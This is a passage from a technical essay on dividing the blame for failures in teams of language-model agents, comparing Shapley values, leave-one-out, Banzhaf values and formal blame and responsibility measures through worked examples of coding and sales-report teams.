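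Shapley values gave the largest reduction in risk in 24 of 30 comparisons across five language models. The count may be off, because GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have identical results under all five methods when three market actions are replaced, which looks like a copying error. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions that Shapley values ranked as most dangerous raised the risk by 32%. Shapley values average an action's effect over all subsets of the other actions, and this average can differ a lot from the action's effect when nearly every other action stays in place.

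The Shapley method had an advantage in the test over the methods that only read the log, because its calculation had already tried the same safe actions in the same simulation. Both the calculation and the test replay the remaining actions unchanged, so a high score can't show how real agents would respond to the repair.

Tang and colleagues also add up the values by time step to find when a crisis began. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, they find that, on average, most of the risk had built up by about 30% of the way through the run. They could test this claim by replacing every action after that point and checking whether the crisis still happens. Replacing the most dangerous actions doesn't test it.

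A repair can test pair terms if researchers predict the size of the improvement in advance. When no group of three or more agents has a dividend of its own, swapping agent i lowers the failure rate by

φᵢ + ½ Σ I(i, j), summed over all other agents j.

For the coding team's coder, the predicted drop is 0.375 + ½ × (0.50 + 0.05) = 0.65, and swapping the coder does lower the failure rate from 0.80 to 0.15. A method with the correct shares but pair terms of zero would predict a drop of only 0.375. If the prediction and the replays use the same data, they must agree by arithmetic, so the test needs new tasks. The test also checks only the sum of an agent's pair terms. To check one pair, the developer also has to swap both agents together.

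### A test with planted pairs

A brief search found no benchmark that plants faults in pairs of language-model agents, although one may exist. Sharma's pairs are pairs of messages, and the planted pair that Shah used to test replay software consists of two steps in one run. The sales-report team could serve as a test, because its three kinds of failure have equal shares but different pair terms.

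We start with reports that the reference researcher and the reference analyst get right. For the unit mix-up, a small program deletes the units from the deployed researcher's figures, and we tell the deployed analyst to assume plain dollars. For the case where either fault alone causes a failure, the program gives the deployed researcher a table for the wrong year and adds an error to the deployed analyst's calculation. For errors on different reports, it supplies the wrong table only on foreign reports and adds the calculation error only on domestic ones. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes suitable software, which sits between an agent and its tools, its model or the other agents. It can, for example, send a task to the wrong agent, and it keeps a separate record of every fault it causes.

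The team also needs an agent with a visible but harmless fault, such as a checker that misspells headings, so that a method can't succeed by blaming whichever agents look faulty. We would have to confirm that the misspelling stays harmless when the other faults are present.

The planted faults won't always work. An analyst might notice that a figure is far too small and ask about it despite its instructions. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) points out that the records of a run may confirm the violation that a planted change should have caused, rule it out, or leave the question open. So the correct answer has to come from the measured failure rates of all four mixed teams, and the methods should be tested on fresh runs.

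Suppose one report in ten comes out right despite the faults. Each agent's share is then 0.45 in all three cases, so a method that reports only shares cannot distinguish them. The pair term is +0.90 for the unit mix-up, −0.90 when either fault is enough to cause failure, and 0 for errors on different reports. With 20 replays of each of the four mixed teams, the standard error of the pair term is at most 0.17, so 80 replays per case are usually enough for a replay method to identify the case correctly.

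The test should also include more than one set of reference agents. If the reference analyst also assumes plain dollars, the researcher's share of the unit mix-up rises to 0.90 and the pair term falls to zero, although the deployed agents and their logs have not changed. A method that uses only those logs would give the same answer for both sets, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

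## Is an agent's share of the failure its share of the blame?

Suppose the coding team's shares are accurate: 0.25 for the planner, 0.375 for the coder and 0.075 for the tester. A developer can use these numbers to plan repairs, but a company that bought each agent from a different supplier and wants compensation needs to know who was to blame. Several researchers have used Shapley values to assign blame, and their work shows where an agent's blame differs from its effect on the failure.

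### Blame as lost reward

In their 2021 work on blame, Triantafyllou and colleagues treat it as an amount of lost reward. Let J be the total reward the team can expect over a run, with later rewards counting slightly less. The loss to divide is

Δ = J(best joint behaviour) − J(actual behaviour).

Δ(S) is the reward the team would gain if the agents in S switched to the reference described earlier, which is their best behaviour when the other agents stay unchanged. Adding agents to S never lowers Δ(S), because the added agents can keep their old behaviour, so no agent's Shapley value is negative. In the failure game, a Shapley value can be negative because replacing an agent with a fixed reference agent can make things worse.

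Some of the properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues ask for are the Shapley axioms, and others are specific to blame. One blame property caps the blame of a group S at Δ(S), the loss the group could have prevented without help. The Shapley value exceeds this cap whenever two faults mask each other. If the researcher uses the wrong year and the analyst makes an arithmetic error, neither could have saved the report alone. Each therefore has a cap of zero but gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

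Another property, which the paper calls performance monotonicity, concerns incentives. If an agent changes its behaviour so that the team does better while its teammates' behaviour stays the same, its blame should not rise.

### Doing better and getting more blame

No method can satisfy performance monotonicity while also distributing the whole loss, treating equal agents equally and sparing agents that have no effect. The proof uses two agents that each choose one of three actions, once, for a joint reward:

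| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents play 0. The team loses 2, and either agent could have prevented the whole loss by playing 2. Their positions are the same, so each must get a blame of 1.

Suppose agent 1 plays action 1 instead. The reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer change the reward, since every reward in that row is 0.9. Agent 2 must therefore get no blame, which leaves all 1.1 to agent 1. Agent 1's blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

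The same conflict arises with fixed reference agents. Suppose the planner writes the day first, the coder reads the month first, and the reference agents handle dates clearly. The team always fails, and each agent's share is 0.5. If an update makes the planner leave the date out of 80% of tasks and spell out the month in the rest, the team fails only 80% of the time. But the planner's share rises to 0.8 and the coder's drops to zero, because no coder can recover a missing date.

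0.8 is the right number for deciding what to repair, because swapping the planner would now remove every failure and swapping the coder would remove none. But it is a bad basis for a penalty, because a supplier who paid in proportion to its agent's share would lose money by releasing the update.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the effect in a simulation, where two agents steer one figure across a grid in which some cells carry penalties. The first agent chooses the moves and makes mistakes. The second can replace any move with a good one, for a penalty of 0.05 each time, and it plans these interventions using a model of how reliable the first agent is. When the model is correct, the second agent acts as well as it can with this partner, but its Shapley value is lower under some incorrect models.

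This happens because, with two agents, the second one's Shapley value is half of what it could gain by changing its own behaviour, plus half of the loss its behaviour would cause if the first agent were perfect. The first half is zero when the model is correct. But every intervention alongside a perfect partner wastes 0.05, so an agent that is right to intervene frequently with its real partner is blamed for what those interventions would waste with a perfect one. An agent that trusted its partner too much would intervene less and could get a lower Shapley value even though the team did worse. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because it compares the agent's behaviour only with other things it could have done alongside its real partner.

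### Four agents that have to move together

Leave-one-out also has a problem when agents need to coordinate. In a second simulation, four agents choose between an upper and a lower level at each step. All four always stay on the upper level, which loses reward. The agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earns the reward only if the total weight of the agents on the lower level reaches a threshold. The simulation tests four thresholds, which require at least one, two, three and four agents to move down, respectively.

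We can calculate the total blame under each method from these weights. In the table, 1 means that the method distributes exactly the whole loss:

| Method | One must move | Two must move | Three must move | Four must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| most blame allowed by the cap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

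As in the sales report, leave-one-out either counts the same loss several times or misses it. Banzhaf values add up to more than the loss when two must move, and to less than the loss in the other three cases.

The last row, average participation, is the compromise that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose. For each non-empty group S of agents, it takes the loss Δ(S) that the group could have prevented and divides it equally among the members that make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the average of its portions over all 2ⁿ − 1 groups.

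In the three-action game, average participation gives agent 1 a blame of 1 when it plays 0 and about 0.73 when it plays 1, so improving lowers its blame. But 0.37 of the remaining loss of 1.1 is then left unassigned. The method also guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, in which an agent's blame can't rise when it does better, provided that the same agents matter before and after. When all four agents have to move, the method leaves 93% of the loss unassigned, which is hard to accept if someone has to pay for the damage.

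### Giving agents the benefit of the doubt

An investigator rarely knows exactly how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this rule Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

One study compared three ways to compute Shapley blame when the agents' behaviour is uncertain. Using a single best estimate of that behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Choosing the plausible behaviour under which the whole team did best kept the total blame from being too high, but one agent could still get more than its true share. Only the third method kept every agent's blame from exceeding its true share. It finds the lowest blame for each agent separately,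 over all plausible behaviours, but it distributed less blame as the uncertainty grew.

A developer with replay data can apply a similar rule by using the lower end of each share's confidence interval. With 20 replays per coalition and estimates equal to the true values, the coding team's planner would get 0.13 instead of 0.25, the coder 0.25 instead of 0.375, and the tester nothing. Together they would bear 0.38 of the 0.70. An interval can miss the true value, so the protection is very likely but not certain. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that agents with reduced penalties have less reason to behave well. More replays reduce this problem, so whoever wants to assign blame has a reason to run them.

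### Responsibility that doesn't add up to one

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. Those degrees add up to 6 because the measure doesn't divide a fixed total among the voters. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

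The measure separates the two sales-report cases that have equal Shapley values. These are the numbers for each agent:

| Method | Unit mix-up (needs both agents) | Wrong year and arithmetic error (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| average participation | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |

In the unit mix-up, the failure already depends on each agent, so k is 0. In the other case, someone would have to correct one error before the failure depended on the other, so k is 1.

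Every method in the table except Shapley gives the agents less in the second case, where each agent made an error bad enough to ruin the report by itself. That seems backwards if the numbers measure blame. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, describe two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time, neither knowing of the other. They argue that both are responsible, even if one bullet happens to arrive first. Chockler and Halpern note that American courts often don't reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, if one of two wrongdoers has no money, the victim can recover everything from the other. A customer harmed by an agent team might then claim the whole loss from one supplier, and the shares would matter only when the suppliers divided the loss among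 themselves.

### What the agents could have known

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

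If the researcher in the unit mix-up expected nine out of ten analysts to ask about a missing unit, its degree of blame would be only 0.1. What a language model expected is hard to tell, but Chockler and Halpern also allow the measure to use what an agent should have known. By that standard, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented dangers has a lot of blame, even though the doctor's own beliefs would give little. If the researcher's instructions included a note that this analyst assumes plain dollars, the researcher's blame by the same standard is 1. The failure rates, and so the Shapley values, could be the same with or without the note.

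Baier and colleagues represent what agents know by describing their decisions as a game tree and marking which situations an agent can't tell apart. A group is causally responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. It is strategically responsible if, at some point, it also knew enough to guarantee a better outcome. In both cases, the group must need every member to meet the condition. They then use the Shapley value to derive each agent's responsibility from that of the groups.

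Suppose the planner and the coder can each choose only between day-first and month-first dates, and their choices don't match. Each is causally responsible, because changing its own choice would have prevented the error. If the planner's message doesn't mention the format, they are strategically responsible only as a pair, since neither could know what the other would choose. If the message states the format and the coder ignores it, the coder alone is strategically responsible.

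If we give every coalition that contains a responsible group a value of 1, each agent gets 1/2 in the causal version, whether or not the planner stated the format. In the strategic version, the coder gets the full 1 if the planner stated the format, and otherwise each agent gets 1/2. The failure game is closer to the causal version, because each replay holds the other agents' programs fixed and doesn't account for what anyone could have known. Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" even for the strategic version, since they don't analyse intentions or values.

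### What it would have cost to prevent the failure

An agent may have foreseen a failure and still have had no reasonable way to prevent it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) therefore scores each alternative action the agent had by multiplying two quantities. The first is how much less likely the agent believed the bad outcome would be if it took that action instead. The second is (N − extra cost)/N, where the extra cost is that of the alternative and N is a number larger than any possible cost that sets how much costs count. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest of these scores.

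Measuring an agent's blame by how much difference it expects its own choice to make fails in groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own choice makes no difference. All of them overfish and the fish die out, yet each fisherman's blameworthiness is near zero.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first apply the formula to groups, taking into account how hard it is to coordinate, and then divide the group's blame with the Shapley value. The fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them spoke the same language.

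When costs are included, a coupling fault no longer has to split equally. Suppose N is 10 and the unit mix-up is judged with knowledge of how both agents behave. Stating the unit has a cost of 1 for the researcher, and asking for it has a cost of 4 for the analyst. The researcher's individual blameworthiness is 0.9 and the analyst's is 0.6. The pair's is 0.9, because it could have used the researcher's lower-cost remedy. The Shapley values are then 0.6 for the researcher and 0.3 for the analyst. The failure game leaves out these costs, so the deployed coder's share doesn't shrink even if the reference coder uses ten times as much computation.

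### Can a score of zero be divided?

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to reward agents for successful runs but reject this method for failed runs. A failed run scores zero, so the agents' credits would have to sum to zero. They argue that this obscures who was responsible and may penalise agents that tried to repair the damage.

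The credits sum to zero only if the comparison team also scores zero. Yang and colleagues define a coalition's value as the score when its members are active and the other agents follow a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing or acting as a frozen reference model. A team that does nothing scores zero, so the objection holds for that baseline but not for a competent reference team. The coding team succeeds 20% of the time and its reference team 90%, so the credits for success rate sum to −0.70. In a single run that fails where the reference team would have succeeded, they sum to −1.

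An agent that repairs another's errors doesn't necessarily get a positive share of the failure either. In the earlier example of a deployed tester that caught many of the coder's errors, the coder's share is 0.25 and the tester's is −0.05, a small credit.

For failed runs, Yang and colleagues propose looking for the first harmful message instead. A judge model reads the opening part of the log and decides whether the run is still on track, and a binary search finds the point where the verdict changes. They want training examples, for which a single bad message and a better alternative may be enough. They present no experiments. The search is reliable only if the verdict changes once. If one agent makes an error, another repairs it and a third makes a new one, the search may find the later error. Like a Who&When label, the search identifies only one agent even when the failure depended on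 two.

### When one agent broke a rule

The Shapley value splits a pair's dividend equally because nothing in the failure rates distinguishes the two agents' parts in it. Chockler and Halpern describe a case where this seems wrong. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999 pounds, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. Removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so the Shapley value gives each person half. Many people would put more of the blame on the person who dumped 900 pounds.

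A weighted Shapley value can express this by splitting each dividend in proportion to fixed weights, here 9 to 1. The weights can't be derived from the failure rates, but they could be based, for example, on whether an agent broke a rule.

Suppose the coding team's specification requires the planner to state the output format, and the planner leaves it out. The coder guesses, which the specification permits. If we assign the whole planner-coder dividend of 0.50 to the planner, the shares become 0.50 for the planner, 0.125 for the coder and 0.075 for the tester. We got the same shares earlier with a reference coder that also guesses, because a coder that guesses already meets the standard for its role.

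However, changing the reference coder also reduced the pair term to zero, which hid a useful repair. Replacing the coder with one that looks up the format would still lower the failure rate from 0.80 to 0.15. It is therefore better to plan repairs with the original failure rates and pair terms, and to reassign the dividend only when assigning blame. Whoever reassigns it should also check that the broken rule caused these failures. They can replay the team with the deployed planner and a program that adds the missing format to the planner's messages. If the failure rate falls by only 0.30, the other 0.20 of the dividend has a different source, and the broken rule doesn't justify assigning that part to the planner.

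If neither agent broke a rule, or both did, an equal split is a reasonable default, though an unequal one may still be better if one agent could have prevented the failure more easily.

Blame based on rules can also fall on a different agent than blame based on effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other was driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes blames the second driver, who obeyed the law. The same problem arises in an agent team if a reference agent succeeds by doing something forbidden, such as reading customer records without permission. The deployed agent then gets a share of the failure for following the rules. The developer can prevent this by using only reference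 agents that follow them too.

The opposite error is harder to remove. If a coder skips a required security check and no attack happens in any replay, the coder's share for skipping the check is zero. Anyone who thinks the coder or its supplier failed in a duty has to show this from the log and the specification.

### The people who joined the agents

Baier and colleagues list three conditions for holding someone responsible: the person can plan and act intentionally, their action contributed to the outcome, and they could have acted otherwise. Replays provide evidence about the second condition. They provide only loose evidence about the third, since a swap shows what a different agent would have done in that position, and none about the first. In Sharma's payment cases, each of two faulty messages got a $14.00 share of a loss, but nobody would blame a message. People disagree about whether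 a language model can deserve blame, and its Shapley value can't resolve that disagreement.

The people who built the team clearly can plan and act intentionally, but they aren't players in the failure game. Someone chose a planner that writes the day first, connected it to a coder that reads the month first, and set no common format. Each agent might work well in another team. Like the fishermen without a common language, agents that can't ask each other questions can't coordinate, so on Friedenberg and Halpern's account they have little blame as a group. Whoever decided which messages they could exchange could have prevented the mismatch with one line in the specification.

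We can include some of these decisions in the calculation by making them players, as we did with the message format in the sales-report team, where the researcher, the analyst and the missing format each got 1/3. If three companies were responsible for these three parts, the shares could be a starting point for dividing the damage. But if one company chose both agents and the format, it is responsible for all three shares, and dividing the failure among its agents doesn't reduce what it owes the customer.
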